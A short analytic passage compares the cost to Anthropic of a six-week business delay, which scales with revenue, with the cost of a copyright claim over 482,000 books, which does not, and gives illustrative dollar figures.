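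Of the two largest costs, the cost of a delay rises with a company's sales, while a claim over 482,000 books doesn't grow with the company's wealth unless a jury chooses a higher amount per work. A six-week pause that lost Anthropic 5% of its revenue for that period would have cost about $27 million at its 2025 rate of sales and about $270 million at its mid-2026 rate.
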